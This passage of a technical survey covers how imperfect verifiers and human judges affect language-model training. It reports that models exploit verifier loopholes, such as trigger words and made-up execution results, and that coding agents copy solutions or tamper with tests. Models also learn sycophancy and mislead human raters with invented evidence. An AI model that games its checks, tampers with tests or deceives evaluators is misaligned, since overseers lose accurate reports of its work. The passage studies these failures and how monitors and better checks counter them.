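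This check wouldn't catch the weak sorting specification, which contains no contradiction. A better approach there is to test the specification on results known to be wrong. Rajan used this idea on programs that grade scientific results. Rajan corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks by methods such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values, then ran the 780 corrupted versions through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations it should have checked had been replaced with "not a number".

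An empty list, a list of zeros and a list with the wrong repeated number would be enough to expose the three weak versions of the sorting specification. But someone has to think of these wrong answers, and a specification that rejects all of them may still accept one that nobody has thought of.

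## What models learn from imperfect checks of code and reasoning

A wrong program that passes its tests does the most harm when the generator learns to write more programs like it. We can't predict this from a verifier's error rate, because the rate doesn't separate random errors from those the generator can learn to trigger.

### How random errors scale the learning signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a share f of bad outputs and rejects a share m of good ones, and its errors depend on nothing else. If g is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, the expected reward is

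f × (1 − g) + (1 − m) × g = f + (1 − f − m) × g = f + J × g

Subtracting the group's mean removes f and leaves the Youden index, J, as the average lead of a good output over a bad one.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and errors change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the lead then becomes

lead = J / √(q(1 − q)), with q = f + J × p

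where p is the share of outputs that are good and q is the share that the verifier accepts. Take the verifier from the first section, with f and m both 0.1, and a generator that is right 20% of the time. Then q is 0.26 and the lead is 1.82. A perfect verifier would give a lead of 2.5, so the errors cost about a quarter of the signal.

From this they derive how quickly the share of good outputs changes during training, in a simplified model where an output is either good or bad:

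rate of change of p = η × p²(1 − p)² × J / √(q(1 − q))

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way, and if J is negative, training makes the generator worse. If p is exactly 0, it stays there, because there are no good outputs to reinforce.

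In this model, random verifier errors change how fast the generator learns but not where it ends up. Late in training, the share of bad outputs falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a good output, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting that share to a hundredth of its value would take about 10 times as long in the first case and 100 times as long in the second. With a KL penalty, random errors also change the endpoint, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a weaker reward signal leaves more bad outputs at that point.

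Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the tests on each program and then changed some of the verdicts at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8% of them.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
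|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The collapse in the last row may be partly an artefact, because the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, and a deteriorating model may write longer answers. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached the same endpoint.

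The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because most of the model's programs were wrong at the start. Accepting 70% of the many wrong programs adds much more noise to the rewards than rejecting 70% of the few right ones. At 13% accuracy, the formula gives a lead of 0.68 for the check that accepts wrong programs and 1.55 for the check that rejects right ones. The second check's real advantage was probably smaller, because it gives so few rewards that most groups of eight programs would contain none and provide no training signal.

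### The same rate of noise, with different results

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained several language models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and based rewards on the share of tests each program passed. Gupta and Joshi and Zhang both cite the study as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The study's main model, Qwen3 8B, tolerated slightly more. Late in training, its average reward on held-out problems was within 1 point of the noise-free result at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%.

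Those averages are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the researchers had only 90 held-out problems. They say the results don't establish a general threshold.

The noise in these runs was also of a mild kind. It inverted the results for a whole group of attempts at once, turning every reward r into 1 − r. This reverses the sign of each advantage A but keeps its size. If it happens to a share ε of groups, the average advantage is

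(1 − ε) × A − ε × A = (1 − 2ε) × A

so 20% noise leaves 60% of the signal, still pointing the right way. The researchers also tried other kinds of noise, all at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best reward that each model reached on the held-out problems, as measured by the correct tests.

| What the noise inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group of attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
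| One test's results for a group of attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

All four kinds of noise shrink the expected difference in reward between a good attempt and a bad one by the same factor, but noise that hits attempts separately did more damage. Suppose the model writes eight correct programs. If noise inverts all eight rewards, they are still equal and every advantage is zero. If it inverts only one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so training discourages a correct program. Such mistakes cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to every update. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

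Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for some of the questions. With 40% of questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B reached a peak reward of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, its reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one wrongly approved more of the incorrect ones. This looks like overoptimization, although the researchers did only one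 training run with each verifier and didn't identify what the model was exploiting.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied exploitable errors directly by planting them in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the right answer. Their two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the correct verifier.

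Rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little harm. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language-detection software, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model can learn to avoid this kind of false negative, but it still has to get the sum right to earn a reward.

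False positives were more dangerous. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the word was "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier.

The rewarded word could come with a change in the rest of the answer. Answers that began with "Certainly" still had mostly correct working. With "Python", the model wrote out some code, made up the result of running it and gave that as the answer, so the verifier rewarded this habit along with the word.

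Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, C:

C = average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger

The true advantage is the advantage an answer would have under a correct verifier. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right ones have a true advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears only in the wrong answers, C is −1. If it appears in one right answer and one wrong one, C is 0.

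They then repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers. The result depended on C and on how often the trigger appeared before training.

| Trigger before training | Appears mostly in better answers | Appears mostly in worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Trigger spreads with correct answers, and accuracy levels off | Trigger dies out and does little harm |

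Gupta and Joshi report that models didn't exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time, because its conditional advantage was too low. An unreliable trigger also earns less on average than correct answers, which earn the reward every time.

The verifier's initial error rate would have predicted these results poorly, because answers that trigger its errors can become more common during training. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept answers close to the right number, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results were worse, particularly for OLMo. This was probably because the verifier now pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

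Such errors can also arise without being planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were just such a phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers and within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, so whether a run fails can depend on whether the model happens to produce outputs that exploit the judge's weakness.

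In the runs that had levelled off, using the correct verifier for one step in ten was enough to keep accuracy rising. In the runs that had collapsed, using it occasionally only slowed the fall, but using it for every second step prevented it.

Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger, because it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once it did, the flawed verifier accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so the model learned only from the training steps that used the correct verifier.

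### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

Zhang ran a similar comparison using errors already present in a widely used test suite. One group of models trained on the original MBPP tests and the other on the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 250 problems, five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the predictions and methods before collecting the data.

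For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems, the model trained on the extra tests led by only 0.20 points, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75, inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The extra tests were also used for scoring, which if anything should have favoured the model trained on them. The upper bound stayed within the margin for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

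The rewarded wrong programs seem to have been mistakes that the models were already making. Their share was at its long-run level within the first few training steps and didn't grow, even in a continuation twice as long. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang could also predict on which problems wrong programs would be rewarded by sampling programs from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives during training.

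This is compatible with the collapse that Egashira and colleagues saw, because a keyword that works on every question is much easier to learn than a collection of unrelated loopholes. Once a model has learned to write "python" for one sum, the trick earns a reward on all the others, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem does not help with the next. These programs also looked like genuine attempts with a bug, so writing them takes most of the same skills as writing correct ones. Zhang's audit showed that only about half of them were really wrong.

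The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so the experiment can't show what a larger model would find in a longer run, or what an agent would do if it could search the web and edit the test files. Averages can also hide weaker results on particular kinds of problems. The main model improved less on held-out problems of the kind where weak tests let wrong programs through, although the other two model families didn't clearly show the same pattern.

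### Training with the true reward in view

Zhang had to measure progress with a second test suite that was itself imperfect. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. Their models explain decisions made by access policies, which are rules that allow or block a request according to ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that forces a given decision.

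The true reward measures how well the features cited in an explanation match those sets. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to any of them. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one set that the explanation cites. The reward combines the two as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and subtracts penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features force a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that cites them along with five irrelevant features has full recall but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

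The researchers then built flawed verifiers and measured the selection error of each before any training. Selection error is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ, with ties counting as half. Choosing at random gives a selection error of 0.5. The measure suits GRPO because GRPO learns from comparisons within a group. A verifier that scores every explanation 0.3 too low still ranks them correctly, so its selection error is zero.

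The next table shows the true reward on held-out policies after 150 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 0.731. Where there are two figures, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to force the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
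| The true reward, with 15% of features misread | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The true reward, with some related features confused | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The flawed verifiers led to four kinds of outcome:

- **Padding.** A verifier that only checks whether the cited features are enough can't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite more and more. In the first run, the verifier reported 0.940 at the end while the true reward had fallen to 0.667.
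- **Starvation.** Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so a verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly all of them full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, the model had nothing to learn from.
- **Dilution.** Misreading features at random wasted much of the signal. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects about 80% of explanations, which makes this noise much heavier than it sounds.
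- **No clear harm.** Verifiers that kept the ranking mostly intact worked about as well as the true reward. They included one with an outdated copy of the policy and one that used a language model to read the explanations.

The researchers had informally expected training to exploit the language model judge because its scores were too high at the start. But its selection error was only 0.090, and the trained model reached 0.865. They tested only one language model judge, in one run.

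Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage, since the verifier with the worst figure caused less harm than several others. It hardly ever produced an update, so it had little opportunity to mislead the model. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produce an update

where damage is how far the true reward ends below the result of training on the true reward itself. The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A likely reason is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the model can move towards, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

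They then repeated the work with different software and with a second model family, and found the same outcomes. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. The verifier that rewards sufficient features did harm in all ten new runs, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven of them.

The size of the harm didn't replicate. The true reward ended 0.218 lower in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 lower in the new runs, and the fitted slopes were about a quarter to a third of their original values. Neither the size nor the numerical precision of the trained weights explained the difference. Starting ability mattered for one model, which showed almost no damage when it began at 0.672 but clear damage when it began at 0.764. Measuring selection error in advance may therefore help developers choose between verifiers, but they can't use it to predict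 how much quality a training run will lose.

### Shortcuts in larger coding agents

A coding agent has more ways to cheat than a model that only writes a function, because it can run commands, read the project's history and sometimes access the internet. The Qwen team describes two defences in *The Verification Horizon*. The first is to remove unsound tasks before training. An AI agent explores each task's environment and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. On the second, harder question, its best F1 score against human labels was 81%. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third.

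The second defence deals with what the agent does. The team reviewed its agent's attempts and found shortcuts in many of them. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent retrieved material containing the solution, and 72% of these passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the testing software passed less often than average. The team attributes this to its earlier work securing the environment, though the agent may also have tampered mostly when it was already failing.

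Tests that check only the final code can't catch a copied solution, because the copied code may be correct. The team therefore added a monitor that examines the agent's commands, network access and file edits, and penalises suspicious patterns during training. Another AI agent regularly reviews recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut and adds them to the monitor's list of patterns.

The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, with and without the monitor during training.

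| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor lowered the agent's total pass rate by nearly 8 points. A developer who looked only at the tests would therefore have picked the agent trained without it, which relied on shortcuts for about two in five of its successes. The training curves show that without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of unflagged successes fell sharply near the end.

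These figures depend on the monitor's definition of a shortcut. An agent that learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect would also bring the flagged share close to zero. An unflagged patch can also still be wrong. The paper's introduction attributes the improvement to both the filter and the monitor, but the detailed comparison varies only the monitor.

The team ran into a related problem when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that looked at the source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote longer and longer code. A judge that operated each page in a browser, clicking and filling in forms, didn't cause this growth and led to better results.

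The team concludes from these experiences that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model grows more capable, so verifiers have to change along with generators. The late fall in unflagged successes supports this conclusion for ordinary test suites. But the experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show that a fixed monitor would have failed. The claim also seems too broad for tasks that a program can specify completely. The exact reward for explaining access policies would be just as correct for a much stronger model, although that model might have nothing left to learn from it. The claim is more convincing for most software, where the tests capture only part of what the user wants.

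### From exploiting tests to other misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns reward hacking, such as exploiting a verifier, can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also misbehaves in situations unrelated to the original exploit. Developers would then have reason to worry about a flawed training task even if they never intended to use the model for that task.

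Removing visible cheating may not undo what the model has learned. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the rate of hacking fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to hack. A low rate of flagged attempts, like the Qwen team's 0.56%, could mean either that the agent never learned the shortcuts or that it learned them and stopped using them.

It is unclear whether accidental false positives carry the same risk. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment contained nothing that looked like cheating, and argues that the wider misbehaviour depends on the model learning something that looks like cheating. If that is right, rewarding a model for code with an accidental bug should be less dangerous than rewarding it for tampering with its tests, but the experiment didn't test this.

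## Human judges: what they settle and where they err

Researchers usually check an automatic verifier against human judgment, but people make mistakes too. How much those mistakes matter depends on the question. People's answers can settle which of two portraits they prefer, but are only evidence about whether a program works, and a test may be better evidence.

### Taste and correctness

Suppose 60% of an image generator's intended users prefer image A to image B. A preference model that scores B higher has made a wrong prediction, because only those users' preferences determine which image is more appealing. If researchers asked the wrong people or showed them the images on small screens, they would need to run a better comparison with people rather than build a better preference model.

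Correctness doesn't depend on how many people agree. Even if nine out of ten programmers approve the faulty leap-year function from earlier, it still gives the wrong answer for 1900, and running it on that year will show this. People still have to decide what the function should do, such as whether it should handle years before the modern calendar.

Many requests involve both taste and correctness. Someone who asks for a picture of three red cups wants it to be attractive and to show three cups. The question "Which image is better?" mixes the two, so it is safer to ask people which picture they prefer and, separately, how many cups they see.

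### Running a fair comparison

The usual method for judging taste is a blind paired comparison. A rater sees a prompt and two outputs, without the models' names, and picks one or declares a tie. The organisers should randomise which output comes first, because raters may favour a position. Ban and colleagues took a similar precaution by running their automatic style detector on each pair of images in both orders.

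Blinding matters because people have opinions about who made something. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes) that maintainers of open-source projects had marked as low-quality AI work. The maintainers had closed most of them without comment or review, and some only because they looked AI-generated. The maintainers may have been right, but we can't infer from their decisions whether the code worked.

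The choice of prompts can decide the winner. Suppose a new generator wins 70% of comparisons on portraits but 40% on diagrams. It would win 64% overall if four in five prompts were for portraits, and 46% if four in five were for diagrams. On Arena, the public leaderboard described earlier, users write their own prompts, so the results apply to the mix of requests those users make.

A majority vote among several raters can make answers to factual questions more accurate. If three people each count the cups correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. When the question is one of taste, a majority vote loses information because a 60–40 split and a unanimous vote both count as a win for image A, so it is better to report the split.

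The wording of the question also affects agreement. The 89.5% agreement mentioned earlier, between two of Ban and colleagues' researchers and an automatic classifier, was for a choice between strict and non-strict prompts. With three categories (strict, neutral and open), agreement was only 77.8%.

Listeners tend to prefer the louder of two otherwise identical clips, so the organisers should match the volume. Raters should also watch each video to the end, because a face that looks perfect in the first second may have changed by the fifth.

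### How many votes a comparison needs

If n people vote independently and a share p of them choose the new model, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a win rate near 50% and a margin of 2 percentage points, we need n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,400 votes. The table also gives the margin in Elo points and the total rating time at 30 seconds per vote.

| Margin on the win rate | Margin in Elo points | Votes needed | Rating time |
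|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | ±70 | 96 | 48 minutes |
| ±5 points | ±35 | 384 | 3 hours |
| ±2 points | ±14 | 2,401 | 20 hours |
| ±1 point | ±7 | 9,604 | 80 hours |

Halving the margin of error on an Arena score takes four times as many votes. The original FLUX.2-dev's score had a margin of ±14, which would take about 2,400 votes if that is a 95% interval and the models it faced were evenly matched with it. Ideogram 4's margin of ±4 would take about 29,000 votes under the same assumptions.

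Even with 2,400 votes, a developer can easily miss a small improvement. If the new model's true win rate is 52%, the confidence interval will still include 50% about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, the developer needs about 4,900 votes.

All these figures assume independent votes, but three votes on the same pair of images are correlated because all three raters see the same lucky or unlucky output. If the correlation between their votes is 0.4, the earlier formula for effective votes gives 3/1.8, or 1.67 independent votes per pair. So 2,400 votes on 800 pairs would count as only about 1,330 independent votes, with a margin of ±2.7 points. Collecting one vote on each of 2,400 pairs is a more efficient way to measure an average win rate.

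The small blind study of Scale-RAE described earlier used three raters and 100 prompts. It found a 61% win rate with an interval from 52% to 70%, which is about as wide as 113 independent votes would give. A study of this size can detect a large difference, but it can hardly distinguish a 53% win rate from an even split.

### Final decisions by people

Developers can use human votes for the final evaluation even when automatic judges make most of the earlier judgments. Ban and colleagues used an automatic judge to choose among versions of their image generators, but relied on blind votes on Arena for the final result. The Qwen team had an automatic judge operate web pages in a browser, and fine-tuned a model on the best of four attempts at each task. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the model's score on the team's human-evaluation benchmark rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an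 automatic benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545. Because people also rated the model higher, it is less likely that the model had only learned to score well with the judge.

Such agreement is reassuring only if the people are looking for the right faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

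OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the launch. The company ran the model on test sets, checked its safety, and had experienced staff spend time talking to it. In an A/B test, it also gave a small number of users the new version and compared the versions on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

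Results on the test sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

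People were on both sides of this disagreement. The users showed whether they liked the replies, while the testers considered whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. Both groups could have been right, but it was a mistake to use the users' approval to decide whether the model behaved as intended.

The A/B test was also a weak check because it overlapped with the training reward. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable replies. If user ratings train a model to be more agreeable, other users will probably favour its replies in an A/B test too.

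The timing of the feedback may also have mattered. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might enjoy being told to quit a job and regret the advice a month later.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when an A/B test looks good. This is sensible, but we can't judge from a single failure how reliable testers' unease is. We would need to count how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A vague concern is most useful when someone turns it into a question others can check, such as whether the model still corrects a user who is plainly wrong. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

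### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A project's maintainers are usually the people best placed to judge a code patch, because they will have to maintain the code afterwards. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI models for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the gold patches.

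METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers could accept it or request changes, and they gave a reason for each rejection. They also estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, because METR had restored old versions of the code, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, even though their projects had merged every one. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the models' test scores exceeded their maintainer scores by 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and by 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the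 tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 gold patches. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% in the example could be from 42% to 62%. METR's margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers were just as likely to reject a good patch by a model as one by a person.

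The maintainers' estimates suggest that they disagreed with the original decisions mainly about finishing touches. They rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The maintainers rejected patches for reasons of both correctness and taste. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which a new test could confirm. Others were wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. Those objections are partly matters of preference, but they count because maintainers decide what enters the project.

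Some of these preferences can become tests once a reviewer has stated them. The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) uses separate programs to check requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as staying compatible with existing code. Many of the AI-written repairs that passed its functional tests violated these requirements.

METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, so better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the figure was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

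In an earlier METR study comparing tests with human review, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were also much harder. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That rate is much lower than in OpenAI's audit, described earlier, which found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The two findings are still compatible, because with one case in 27 the true rate could be as high as 19%.

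### After the merge

A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI coding agents in popular projects, along with 5,044 by people in the same projects and period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain part of the difference.

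Deciding what counted as a fix also took judgment. Agreement (kappa) was 0.77 between human annotators and 0.78 between people and the language model that judged the rest. A language model can therefore match human agreement on a narrow question like this one, but people still had to define the question and label the examples used to check the model.

Ordinary code review also usually involves far fewer people than a study with a panel. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on an analysis by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. A single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's code in 78.9% of them. Projects merged 81.2% of the requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't show that a second reviewer makes no difference,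 because single reviewers mostly handled new features, while larger groups mostly handled fixes.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

People judging whether an answer is correct often rely on how it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They then ask what happens when a model trains on a reward that imitates such judgments.

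In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. One version of the model was rewarded by a scorer trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. Another was rewarded by a scorer trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models.

The other task was to write short programs. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments to train a scorer for these, so they first watched how people checked programs. The evaluators typically wrote two or three very simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The full test suite, which the researchers used as the truth, correlated at only 0.49 with human verdicts.

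Thirty-five people then judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after training. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
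|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

Human approval rose in every case, but the outputs became barely more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, people ended up choosing between two answers less accurately than chance.

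The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments. Their programs were harder to read but contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The time limit was severe, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers in the study also came from people, but they worked in groups of three to five without a time limit. So the results show that hurried individuals became easier to mislead, but not that careful panels would be misled in the same way.

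The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters, but later work has found related effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On a test about product recommendations, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that training on users' ratings could produce manipulative and harmful behaviour.

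*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes scored a flattering answer above a truthful one. However, optimising answers to score higher with this model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

More recent evidence suggests that training can instead make errors easier to detect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model invented evidence when trained to persuade. As training went on, its inventions became easier to identify as false, while the model itself became worse at recognising them. The judges in this test were versions of the model rather than people, so we can't compare the result directly with that of Wen and colleagues. A model may need to hide its errors well only if its audience tries to check.

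Better checking would remove some of these errors cheaply. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking, and that projects collecting human preferences tend to skip this step because it is expensive. A rater who only reads an answer may reward an invented reference, but having a program look up each reference first will catch many of them.

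### Gaming a public leaderboard

Public votes have the weaknesses of any human rating, and a developer can also exploit the rules. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, whose scores each have a standard error of 7 Elo points, and publishes only the best score. That score will be about 11 points too high on average, by luck. The organisers can correct this by collecting new votes for the chosen version before they publish its rating.

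A few dishonest votes can have a similar effect. If a model's supporters can recognise its style and cast 3% of the votes in its comparisons, always for their favourite, a true win rate of 50% becomes 51.5%, a gain of about 10 Elo points. Collecting more votes would shrink the reported margin of error without removing this bias. Ban and colleagues removed votes by careless users before training their preference model, but a determined supporter may look exactly like a careful voter.

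A developer can also raise a model's score honestly by learning what the leaderboard's voters like. If voters favour long answers or saturated colours, a model that produces them will score higher. This is cheating only if someone presents the score as a measure of something else, such as accuracy.

### Users as the source of the reward

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. Its data came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The engineers rarely gave ratings, so the team inferred their judgments from their replies. "Revert to the previous version" is a clear rejection, and repeating a request in other words is an implicit one.

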